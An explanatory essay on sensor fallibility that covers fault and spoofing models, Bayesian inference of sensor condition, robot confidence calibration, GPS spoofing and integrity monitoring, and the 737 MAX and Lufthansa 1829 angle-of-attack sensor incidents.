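# Should AI systems model the fallibility of their own sensors?

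## How a sensor reading can be false, and what it means to model that

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as light, pressure or acceleration, into an electrical signal and then into a number that software can use. Robots, self-driving cars, aircraft and AI models that take in images and sound all act on these numbers. Sometimes the numbers are wrong, for example because a part has worn out or someone has deliberately fed the sensor a false signal. Engineers have long built machines that tolerate small errors, but they agree less on whether a machine should also explicitly represent the possibility that a sensor is broken or under attack, and take it into account when acting.

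Two terms help trace an error to its source. The sensor pipeline is the chain that turns a physical signal into a value the system uses, and it includes the sensing element, the electronics and the software. A percept is what the system infers from that value. For example, the value from a camera might be a grid of pixel intensities, and the percept might be "there is a pedestrian ahead".

### One reading, stage by stage

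*Sensor Security* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2022) explains the general physics of sensors using a pressure sensor as an example. Air pushes on a thin diaphragm, the diaphragm moves, and a capacitor plate, which is the transducer, converts the movement into a voltage. An amplifier and filters clean up the voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter samples it at intervals and turns each sample into a number. A data link carries the number to a controller, which opens a valve or sounds an alarm.

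Barua and Al Faruque write the transducer's output as k·f(S), where S is the physical input, f is the sensor's response to it and k is a constant. If somebody adds a false signal F, the output becomes k·f(S + F). This is a single voltage, so no later stage can recover from it alone how much came from S and how much from F.

Some deceptions don't make the sensor malfunction. If an intruder changes the pressure of a room by switching its ventilation on and off, the sensor measures the new pressure correctly. A system can also misinterpret an accurate reading, as when a printed pattern causes an image classifier to mislabel an object that the camera recorded correctly.

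*SoK* (security researchers' shorthand for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), gives the most systematic account of what can go wrong between a stimulus and its measurement. The survey calls a sensor's intended mapping from stimulus to measurement "in-band". Real components also respond to signals they weren't meant to measure, and these "out-of-band" responses come in two classes. An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but stronger or faster than the design allows, as when a microphone responds to sound too high for people to hear. A cross-field signal is of the wrong physical kind, as when light falling on a microphone produces a voice recording.

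Nearly every stage of the pipeline has such a weakness. Transducers and amplifiers saturate, so all inputs beyond a certain strength give the same output. Some transducers resonate with sound. Filters let through part of what they should block. A converter that samples too slowly records a fast oscillation as a slow one. Wires act as antennas, and fluctuations in the power supply can leak into the measurement. All of this can happen without an attacker. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors mounted at certain places on a circuit board gave inaccurate measurements because the whole assembly resonated. Data sheets do not list these responses, and ordinary testing tends to miss them because it checks accuracy with the signals a sensor is supposed to receive.

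The classification deliberately excludes the spoofing of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, because the false signal is the same kind of light the sensor is designed to detect. Shielding and filtering can help against out-of-band signals, but to stop an in-band signal they would have to block the real one too.

Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour the attack, which may exaggerate how practical it is. They scored published attacks on the knowledge, distance, cost and bulk of apparatus involved, and found that many of the electromagnetic ones work only at short range and with expensive, unwieldy devices. In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) examined the same concern by testing 12 known attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles (six kinds, each in a demonstrated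 and a worst-case version). At first they could not reproduce six of the 12. The attacks had 4.4 preconditions on average, many of which the original papers had not reported. Once the team met the preconditions, 11 of the 12 succeeded, and in 30,059 logs from real users, an average of 57% of vehicle configurations satisfied them. The published demonstrations therefore make the attacks look easier than they are, but the developers who had dismissed them as impractical were also wrong.

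A false reading does not always cause a wrong action. Xiao and colleagues examine three features of modern machines that can prevent one and conclude that none is a complete defence. Feedback control makes readings partly predictable from the machine's own recent actions, which helps to expose an abnormal reading, but a camera stabiliser that corrects for a false tilt shakes the camera. Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, allows cross-checking, but in some fusion algorithms one sensor dominates under certain conditions, and falsifying that sensor is enough to falsify the estimate. Neural networks can tolerate limited corruption of an image or a recording, but they can also fail badly when an attacker has optimised the corruption against them.

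### Noise, faults and spoofing

Engineers use the word "error" for three quite different things. Noise is the scatter that every sensor shows around the true value. It is usually small, it is present all the time, and if it is independent from one reading to the next, averaging reduces it. A fault is a wrong reading that nobody intended: a value that sticks, a wire connected backwards. Faults can be large and can last, so averaging a hundred readings from a stuck gauge gives the stuck value with great precision. Spoofing means deliberately causing a sensor pipeline to deliver a false but plausible reading. (Jamming, which drowns the signal so that no usable reading arrives, is easier to notice.)

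An engineer can estimate the rate of noise and common faults from past data, but a spoofing adversary chooses the size and timing of the error and can keep it within limits that look normal. An adversary may also affect several sensors at once. Xiao and colleagues note that interference travelling along a cable can hit every redundant sensor attached to it. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several sensors wrong together, and it is one reason why voting among sensors has limits.

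### Ignore it, harden against it, or infer it

A designer can respond to false readings in three ways. The simplest is to stop using a sensor whose readings look wrong. The autopilot programs that Kim and colleagues studied do this. They run several position estimators in parallel, each using a different gyroscope and accelerometer, and score each one by the gap between its estimate and the measurements. When the estimator in use has the worst score, they switch to another. Four of the attacks worked because of flaws in the fail-safe logic.

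A system that can ignore a sensor also needs a test for when to do so, and a crude test discards good data. *Alaskan North Slope climate change just outran one of our tools* (Arndt, 2017) describes an algorithm at the US National Centers for Environmental Information that compares each weather station with its neighbours. It flags any station that drifts away from them, because drift usually means that somebody moved the station or changed an instrument. In December 2017 it rejected the last 16 months of data from Utqiaġvik, the northernmost town in Alaska. The thermometer was fine, but sea ice had retreated, and Octobers since 2000 had been 7.8°F warmer than those of 1979–99. The rejection made northern Alaska look slightly cooler than it was in the national analysis. The algorithm had very few neighbouring stations to compare with, and it did not check whether the instrument or the climate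 had changed.

The second response is to make the system insensitive to errors. In machine learning this often means adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately corrupted inputs so that it performs well despite them. The model may still give the right answer when part of an image is corrupt, but its output may not alert a maintenance crew or safety monitor to the problem. The protection is also least certain against corruptions unlike those in training. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) lists adversarial training among the defences that an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, will bypass.

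The remaining option is to treat the condition of the sensor as one more unknown and infer it from the evidence, along with the state of the world. This takes a sensor model, a representation of how likely each reading is. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2007) give the textbook form as P(z | x), the probability of measurement z given that the robot is at position x. That form can already allow for bad readings. In slides by the CEI Lab, the model of a range finder is a weighted mixture of four cases: a roughly correct distance, one that is too short, the maximum value, and a random number. The weights are fixed, however, and the model draws each reading afresh. A range finder that has returned nonsense for the past minute gets as much credit on its next reading as it did on its first. The explicit version adds a term:

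P(reading | world, sensor condition)

together with a prior probability for each condition and, usually, a rule for how the condition changes over time.

In *Sensor Validation using Dynamic Belief Networks*, first published in 1992, Nicholson and Brady (2013) tracked an object through four regions in a row, with a light beam across each of the three boundaries. Suppose the beam between regions 1 and 2 signals a crossing, and then the beam between regions 3 and 4 does, with no signal from the middle beam. One object could not have made both crossings without also crossing the middle beam, so a network that treats its sensors as perfect assigns this evidence zero probability. When Nicholson and Brady allowed each signal a 1% chance of being wrong, the network gave two explanations a probability of about 48% each. After two more signals from the far beam, it put the probability that the original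 crossing had never happened at 99.6%.

That settled where the object was but didn't explain why the data had been bad. So Nicholson and Brady added a node for each sensor with two states, working and defective, and linked it to the same sensor's node at later time steps. An error now therefore raises the probability that the sensor will be defective later. It also raises the probability that the sensor was defective earlier. With a 1% prior chance of a defect and a 1% chance of breaking at each step, a sensor that has just proved defective has a 50.25% chance of having been defective from the start.

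Later systems use the same structure at larger scale. For gas turbines, *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) describes a bank of filters, each modeling a different sensor fault. The filter that best predicts the observations gains probability. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) gives every sensor a binary state variable and computes the probability of each state from all the observations together.

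Hallyburton and Pajic extend the approach to deliberate attack. Their system, MATE, pools objects detected by several vehicles and roadside units and keeps a probability distribution over how far to trust each unit and each object. It works out which areas each unit can see, so that a car behind a lorry isn't penalised for missing objects the lorry hides. A unit's score rises when it agrees with trusted units and falls when it contradicts them. MATE weights contradictions more heavily, so a unit loses trust faster than it gains it.

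### An obstacle that may not be there

A small calculation shows what the extra term does. The figures are invented. A car approaches a stretch of road where the prior probability of an obstacle is 1%. Its lidar detects a real obstacle 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. The lidar reports an obstacle. Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it predicted the evidence, gives

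(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

The model can also include a 2% chance that somebody has compromised the lidar, in which case the lidar reports an obstacle whatever is on the road. There are then three main ways to get a report, which are a working lidar and a real obstacle (0.98 × 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0093), a working lidar and a false alarm (about 0.001), and a compromised lidar (0.02). Including the possibility of compromise lowers the probability of an obstacle, given a report, to about 31%. The report also raises the probability of compromise from 2% to about 66%.

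A camera can break the tie. Suppose it detects 90% of obstacles, gives false alarms 1% of the time, and can't be tampered with by the attacker. Comparing its reading with the other sensor's is a consistency check, which tests whether two or more sources could all be right at once.

| Evidence | Obstacle | Lidar compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 2% |
| Lidar reports an obstacle | 31% | 66% |
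| Lidar reports one, camera agrees | 98% | 4% |
| Lidar reports one, camera does not | 4% | 91% |

The camera's reading moves the estimate of the lidar's condition from 66% to either 4% or 91%, even though the camera doesn't measure the lidar's electronics. This happens only because both sensors' readings depend on the same road.

For one lidar report, a sceptic could get the same 31% without a variable for compromise, by raising the assumed false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 2.1%. But the two models give different results if the lidar reports the obstacle again on the next scan. If false alarms are independent events with a 2.1% rate, two in a row are very unlikely, and the probability of a real obstacle rises to about 95%. If compromise is a lasting condition, a compromised lidar would be expected to repeat its report, so the probability stays at 31%. Only the model with a persistent sensor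 condition accounts for how little a repeated report from one suspect sensor adds.

Doubting a sensor need not change what the car does. Suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. Braking is then right whenever 100 × p exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability of an obstacle, so the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The car should therefore brake at 91%, at 31%, and even at 4%, when the camera sees nothing and the lidar is almost certainly compromised. (When the lidar reports nothing, the probability drops to about 0.05% and the car drives on.) If a collision were only ten times as bad as a stop, as it might be for a slow warehouse robot facing a cardboard box, the threshold would be about 9%, and the camera seeing nothing would be enough to change the decision from braking to driving on. An attacker who wants the car to stop succeeds even if the car estimates the probabilities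 correctly. But the 91% probability that the lidar is compromised can still affect whether the car, after stopping, keeps relying on the lidar, drives more slowly, or calls for a human.

### Calibration

A probability like 31% is useful only if it is accurate, and the standard test is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the claim is right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) writes this condition as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the confidence a robot reports and Y is 1 if it succeeds. A calibrated robot should therefore complete 80% of the trials on which it reports 80% confidence. In a fleet where 2% of lidars are compromised as described above, cars that ignore this possibility report 91% confidence in each detection but are right 31% of the time.

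Calibration differs from the ability to tell successes from failures. A forecaster who predicts the average success rate for every trial is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which trials will fail. A robot that reports 95% confidence before every success and 94% before every failure separates the two perfectly but is badly calibrated. *CalVLA* (2026) draws this distinction for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It also observes that a robot controlled by such a model can keep issuing confident actions after its gripper has missed the object.

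Zollo and Zemel tested four of these models in simulation, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. They used the average probability that a model gave to its chosen movements as its confidence score. In the models whose runs they followed from start to finish, calibration improved until about the middle of a task and then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed attempt, a model can still give its next movement a high probability even though the attempt can no longer succeed. *VLAConf* (2026) instead uses the images and joint readings so far to estimate the probability that the current attempt will succeed, then rescales that estimate to match observed outcomes. But a dirty lens, a slippery cup and an ambiguous instruction can all produce the same low probability of success, so good calibration about the task is no substitute for a model of the sensor.

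### For and against explicit modelling

The argument in favour goes back at least to Thrun (2000), who conjectured in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics* that a robot representing its own uncertainty and acting on it would do better than one that did not. Representing the sensor's condition separately also lets the robot diagnose a failure and choose a remedy to suit it. *Handling Sensing Failures in Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes a robot that actively tests its sensors and surroundings to classify a failure, then recalibrates the sensor, switches to another source or takes corrective action, depending on the type. Hallyburton and Pajic also measured some benefit under attack. In their simulated road junctions with four observing units, MATE removed 94% of the extra tracking error caused by false objects from one compromised unit, and an average of 76% when two were compromised. These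 results come from simulations of attacks they designed themselves, but two compromised units out of four is a hard case, and a system that simply averaged its inputs did much worse.

One argument against modeling compromise is that the numbers it requires are hard to justify. The obstacle calculation needed a prior for compromise and a description of how a compromised lidar behaves, and the result depends heavily on both. If the prior is 0.1% instead of 2%, the probability of an obstacle after one report is 83%; if it is 10%, the probability is 9%. If compromise makes the lidar go silent instead of raising alarms, the probability after a report stays at the original 91%. *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults* (2016) describes the general problem that engineers should know how a working sensor behaves but may be unable to list every way it can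 fail. A contradiction also doesn't show which sensor is faulty. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) has to separate real faults from apparent ones, because one bad sensor can make the healthy sensors compared with it look faulty too. MATE has the same difficulty. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that attackers who coordinate can vouch for each other's false objects, and that when only one unit can see an object, there is nothing to check it against. A designer who lacks a second source and a defensible prior may do better to spend the money on another sensor.

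## Satellite navigation: aircraft and ships given false positions

The United States runs the best-known satellite navigation constellation, the Global Positioning System (GPS). Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in much the same way, and aviation documents call them all GNSS, for global navigation satellite system. A receiver needs signals from only four satellites and usually picks up eight or more at once in open country, so it can use the extra signals as a check. That check can fail when one transmitter on the ground imitates a whole set of satellites, because the signals are then no longer independent of each other.

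### From signals to a position

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time, which it takes from an atomic clock. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap, though, and an error of one millionth of a second amounts to 300 metres. So the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside the three coordinates of its position. For satellite i the equation is

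ρᵢ = |p − sᵢ| + c·b + εᵢ

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, p the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light, b the clock error and εᵢ noise. Four satellites give four equations, which are enough to solve for position and time together. That makes the receiver a very accurate clock as well, and it means that a false signal can give it the wrong time as well as the wrong place.

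Nothing in the equation identifies the sender. The genuine signals travel about 20,000 km and are very weak when they arrive. Their format is public so anyone can build a receiver. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) point out in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* that civil signals typically have neither encryption nor authentication. A stronger counterfeit in the right format can displace the genuine signals, and the receiver then computes a position from the counterfeit in the usual way.

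Spoofing makes a receiver report a false position, while jamming leaves it with no position. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), written for the trade association's member airlines, treats spoofing as the greater safety risk because it can put a false position on the cockpit displays without triggering any warning.

*Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters* (2026), a working paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, says that a 2003 conference offered no specific remedy for spoofing because experts considered it difficult to do and easy to detect by normal procedures (RFI is radio frequency interference). In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to lead a superyacht off course in the Mediterranean. The owner had consented to the test, and the false signals set off no alarm on the bridge.

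### Checking the satellites against each other

Aircraft receivers commonly run a test known as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which uses the surplus satellites to look for a faulty one. The receiver starts from a rough guess at its position and clock error and works out what each distance would be if the guess were right. The gaps between measured and expected distances form a list y, with one entry per satellite. Close to the guess, these gaps depend almost linearly on x, the four corrections that the guess needs:

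y = Hx + ε

H has four columns and one row for each of the n satellites, and its entries depend only on the directions of the satellites. With more than four satellites, noise means that no x will normally fit every entry exactly, so the receiver picks the one with the smallest sum of squared misfits. This is the least-squares solution:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy

The misfits that remain are the residuals, r = y − Hx̂. The receiver adds up their squares and divides by σ², the variance of the noise:

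T = rᵀr / σ²

If there is only ordinary noise, T follows a chi-square distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom, so it averages n − 4. The designer decides how many false alarms are acceptable and sets the receiver to raise an alarm when T exceeds the matching threshold. For example, with seven satellites, noise of 5 metres and a tolerance of one false alarm in 1,000 tests, T should average 3 without a fault, and the threshold is about 16.3. A fault that adds 50 metres to one satellite's distance raises T to about 46, averaged over the seven satellites it might affect.

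With only four satellites, the solution fits any measurements perfectly, so the residuals are zero and the receiver can't use them to detect an error. A fifth satellite makes detection possible. To find the bad satellite, the receiver leaves out each one in turn and tests the rest. Five satellites are too few for this, because every group of four fits perfectly. With six, each group has five members, which is enough to test. Ideally, only the group without the bad satellite passes, and the receiver uses that group.

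Now suppose that every signal is false and that all of them fit one false position. Call the shift in position and clock error d. The measurements become y = H(x + d) + ε, and least squares gives an estimate near x + d. Subtracting the fitted values removes d, so the residuals are the same as they would be with true signals. The linear equation holds only near the guess, but the receiver repeats the calculation until it converges on the false position, where again only noise remains. In the example, T still averages 3, whether the false position is 50 metres away or 50 km.

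RAIM therefore contains a narrow sensor model. It covers the case where every satellite works and the case where one fails, but not the case where all the signals are false together. That was reasonable when the main worry was a failing satellite clock. RAIM can still catch a clumsy attack if some genuine signals get through, because they will disagree with the false ones. But if most of the signals are false, the test can reject the genuine ones instead. Newer versions use several constellations, so a false GPS position also has to agree with Galileo's, which makes spoofing harder but not impossible. The 2025 edition of ICAO's manual has guidance on one of these versions.

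### Checking against inertial navigation

An inertial unit gives a second opinion that doesn't depend on radio. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure how a vehicle speeds up, slows down and turns, and a computer adds up these movements from a known starting point to predict where the vehicle is now. The test takes the difference ν between the received and the predicted position and scales it by the error that engineers expect:

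D² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

S is the covariance of the difference, combining the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the received position. If the expected error is the same in every direction, D is the distance between the two positions divided by that error. For a horizontal position, a threshold of 13.8 on D² gives one false alarm in 1,000 checks. With an expected error of 1 km in each direction, a received position 5 km from the prediction has a D² of 25 and fails. The test does not detect errors that keep D² below the threshold.

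The prediction also gets worse with time, because small errors in measured acceleration build up. An airliner's unit may drift by about a nautical mile an hour, and the tolerance has to widen to match. Even so, ICAO slides (2026) single out inertial systems as a source of robustness against interference. Few merchant ships carry a unit of that quality. The others have a compass, a speed log, radar and the view from the bridge, and somebody has to compare these with the satellite position.

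### How much interference there is

The counts vary widely with the method. An ICAO regional safety report listed 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Jamming accounted for 25,756 and spoofing for 10,497, but spoofing had risen faster, by 375% compared with 58% for jamming. IATA, which uses data that aircraft record automatically, gives a provisional figure for 2025 of 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights, twice the 2021 rate.

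These two rates are not strictly comparable, because they cover different regions and periods, and an aircraft can lose GPS without anyone interfering. But pilots report only a small part of what happens. In ICAO's slides, the reporting ratio ranged from 2.6% to 8.1% over the six months to May 2026. At a meeting in May 2025, ICAO's staff said that the Asia-Pacific office had received no incident reports since the previous year. When they asked the affected states directly, Thailand sent compiled data and India sent hundreds of separate forms, which the office could not process.

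Some regional figures are high by any method. A European paper to the ICAO Assembly reports that yearly events reported in Europe rose from 3,200 in 2022 to 12,000 in 2024. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) states that six European states told ICAO that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights. According to the news site Travel Tomorrow, these flights were in the Baltic between January and April 2025, and 27.4% of flights there were affected in April.

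The most thorough count for ships comes from Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech. They collected about ten weeks of reports from more than 367,000 vessels around the turn of 2025, using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and GPS position. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its recent speed and heading. It flagged any report that was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or put the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour window were flagged, and found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships.

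A broken transponder or a crew falsifying its own position can produce a track like that. (The study found between 16 and 215 ships on sanctions lists that were probably falsifying their positions.) The team therefore looked for other ships with the same problem at the same time and place, and found 31 hotspots. In 13 of these, outside evidence supports spoofing. Another nine have a distinctive pattern but no outside evidence, and the remaining nine are only suggestive. In parts of the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Off Gaza, their reported positions jumped to an airport in Jordan, so the interference was probably aimed at something else, such as drones.

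This method uses the property that defeats RAIM. A single receiver can't tell that all its signals are false, but when dozens of ships with separate histories jump together, a common cause outside the ships is much more likely than dozens of separate faults. The team checked for false alarms in 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and the median share of flagged ships was below 0.1%. The main weakness is that AIS contains the positions receivers computed, not the radio signals, so for the nine hotspots without outside evidence, including one in the Gulf of Mexico, the case for spoofing depends on the shape and timing of the tracks. The study also misses small shifts and short episodes, so its total is a lower bound.

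### What investigators know about three incidents

One of the better-supported hotspots is in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. There is good evidence of interference. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which passes security warnings to shipping, said several vessels had reported hours of GPS trouble, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The ship's AIS track also shifted onto a false straight line before the grounding. Raymaker and colleagues found other ships on the same line in January 2025, at a latitude that matched to the fifth decimal place.

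It is less certain whether the interference caused the grounding. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that within three days Windward, a company that analyses ship movements, called spoofing the likely cause. A second tracking company agreed, but the ship's operator has not publicly confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. AIS data show that the receiver had a false position, but not whether the officers steered by it or what they saw on radar and with their own eyes.

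Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages by radio. The tracks of at least seven ships showed sudden jumps, and one large container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots. All of them reached port safely. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, quote minutes in which the local harbour safety committee named a GPS testing event as "the likely cause". Haley and Goward think a particular test at the Point Mugu Sea Range is the best candidate, but say the data are inconclusive. The jumps are consistent with spoofing, though nobody has established that anyone meant to deceive the ships.

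The third case, which involved jamming, began shortly before midnight on 13 May 2026, when a Beech King Air air ambulance left Roswell, New Mexico, to collect a patient in Ruidoso. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, states that the US military was jamming GPS in the area and that the crew's flight briefing included a notice about it. Eight minutes into the flight, the pilot told the controller that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading. Three other aircraft reported the same loss. The controller's supervisor got the military to stop. The crew then reported "a visual on Ruidoso" and accepted a visual approach, and the supervisor told the military that it could resume. About five minutes later, on a moonless night, the aircraft hit a mountain that lay between it and the airport, killing all four people on board.

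The jamming and the loss of GPS are established, but the cause of the crash is not. *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin from the U.S. Department of the Interior, says that the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation capability. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the final report is due in 2027. It also quotes John Cox, a retired airline pilot, who says that losing GPS should not cause a crash and that other factors must have been involved. The crew knew that their GPS had failed, which they might not have known if it had been spoofed.

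### How one false position becomes many

A false position quickly reaches other equipment. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes a ship on which one of three GPS units began to give wrong positions with no attacker involved, probably because of a faulty antenna. The error appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the AIS, even though the ship had two other GPS units. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that it would normally have passed at 1,500 metres, and the pilot noticed the problem only on seeing a navigation light show red.

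Aircraft have more systems that can go wrong in this way. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If a false position is over mountains, the system may call "Pull up" when the aircraft is over flat land or high above any terrain. The system may also stay silent as the aircraft approaches a mountain if the false position is over a plain. A false time can disrupt text messages between pilots and controllers, because the equipment uses time stamps to check whether a message is current.

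The effect on inertial navigation is worse, because it can disable the comparison test. Many aircraft use satellite positions to correct the drift of the inertial unit. If the navigation computer accepts a false position, it can pass the error on to the inertial estimate, which then agrees with the satellite position instead of exposing the error. Designers included the correction because it improves accuracy on every ordinary flight, but it also creates this common-mode failure. Receivers may also remain impaired after the interference ends. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that they often took more than 30 minutes to recover. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation* (2026), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, warns that interference can affect systems that nobody had previously recognised as dependent on GNSS.

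Repeated false warnings also make people less likely to respond to true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Suppose that real terrain triggers a warning on 1 flight in 100,000 and spoofing triggers a false one on 1 flight in 1,000 (both figures are invented). About 99% of warnings are then false, and a crew that flies the route regularly may never hear a true one. The crew will correctly learn to expect false alarms, but ignoring a warning would still be a mistake, because a 1% chance of hitting a mountain easily justifies a climb that is probably unnecessary. The crew may also carry the habit of ignoring warnings to places without spoofing, where nearly every warning is true.

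An aircraft that separately estimated its receiver's condition could mark terrain warnings as unreliable while its position was in doubt. The crew would then have reason to distrust a warning in one area and obey it in another. But the label wouldn't restore the missing protection, and it wouldn't appear if the aircraft failed to detect the spoofing. ICAO now lists interference as a precursor to collisions with terrain, mid-air collisions and loss of control.

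### Procedures and signed signals

Official guidance relies mainly on people and older equipment. IATA tells airlines to look for interference notices before a flight and to check that routes and approaches without satellite navigation are available. In the air, crews should compare their position with ground radio beacons, the inertial unit, what they can see and the position air traffic control has for them, then use whichever of these still works. At sea, the EU naval information centre MSCIO advised ships in affected parts of the Red Sea in a May 2025 report to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation. ICAO's Assembly adopted a resolution in 2025 urging states to make their navigation systems more resilient, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide for air traffic control providers from their trade association, CANSO. CANSO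 also wants states to keep a minimum network of ground beacons.

This advice works best once somebody suspects a problem, and spoofing is harder to detect than jamming, which is easy to notice. Comparing the position with an inertial unit doesn't help if the error has already spread to that unit. The guidance also cannot stop the interference at its source. IATA says that military forces are the most significant originators of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and that some states have continued despite ICAO's requests. In its 2025 safety report, quoted in the RNT Foundation's *ICAO*, ICAO does not expect a full solution in the short term.

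Signal authentication lets the receiver check who produced the data. Galileo has offered this to all users since July 2025 through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellite sends its navigation data with a short tag, which the system computes from the data and a secret key. The satellite normally reveals the key about half a minute later. The receiver then recomputes the tag and confirms, through a chain of one-way calculations, that the key leads back to one that Galileo's operators digitally signed. To produce a valid tag in time, a forger would need the key before its release. The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock of its own to reject tags that arrive after their key has become public.

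OSNMA authenticates the data about the satellite's orbit and clock, but the receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time, which OSNMA doesn't authenticate. If someone records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them, their authentication tags can still be valid. Authentication also doesn't help against jamming, and it protects only receivers that can process Galileo's tags. The civil GPS signals that most ships and aircraft depend on have no equivalent in regular service.

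## Aircraft angle-of-attack sensors: relying on one, and letting several vote

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. This is different from the nose's angle to the horizon, since a sinking aircraft with a level nose can still meet the air steeply from below. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. Automatic flight controls use the angle to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall, and some push the nose down when it gets too close.

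The usual angle-of-attack sensor is a small heated vane on the side of the fuselage, which turns with the airflow like a weathervane. Vanes jam, freeze and go out of adjustment, so airliners carry two or three. Two well-documented cases show what can happen when software relies on one sensor and when it lets several vote.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The larger engines of the Boeing 737 MAX made its nose easier to pull up in the last few degrees before a stall. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that a pilot who knew about this could fly the aircraft perfectly well, but that the handling did not meet certification rules. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on readings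 from only one.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, traced the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was MCAS's only source of data (*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). According to Aviation Safety Network, one erroneously high reading was enough to produce repeated nose-down commands. The previous flight had suffered similar problems, but its crew recorded them incompletely, so the fault was not repaired. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that an alert meant to show a disagreement between the two sensors was not working, so it did not warn the crew.

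Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). False data from one sensor had again set off MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people.

In the redesign, the flight computers compare the readings from both sensors before MCAS can act. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not use them, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that MCAS now activates only once and never pushes harder than the pilot can counteract with the control column alone. The disagreement alert is now active on every aircraft.

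Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. That is enough here, because the aircraft is flyable without MCAS and the safe response to a disagreement is to leave MCAS off. The limits on how often and how hard MCAS can push the nose down matter as much as the comparison, since they also protect the crew if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

### Two frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829

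An Airbus A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors. Its high angle-of-attack protection takes over when the measured angle passes a threshold and lowers the nose until the measured angle returns to that threshold. The threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound.

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829 left Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. The German accident investigators, BFU (2015), report that angle-of-attack sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° eight minutes into the flight and sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later, while the third sensor kept working. Airbus concluded that the two stuck sensors had frozen as the aircraft climbed through air at −35°C.

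The flight computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. This rule favours a pair that agrees. If two sensors read a and the third reads b, the average is twice as far from b as from a, so the third sensor reaches the rejection limit first, whether it is right or wrong. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed, the computers used only those two in later calculations.

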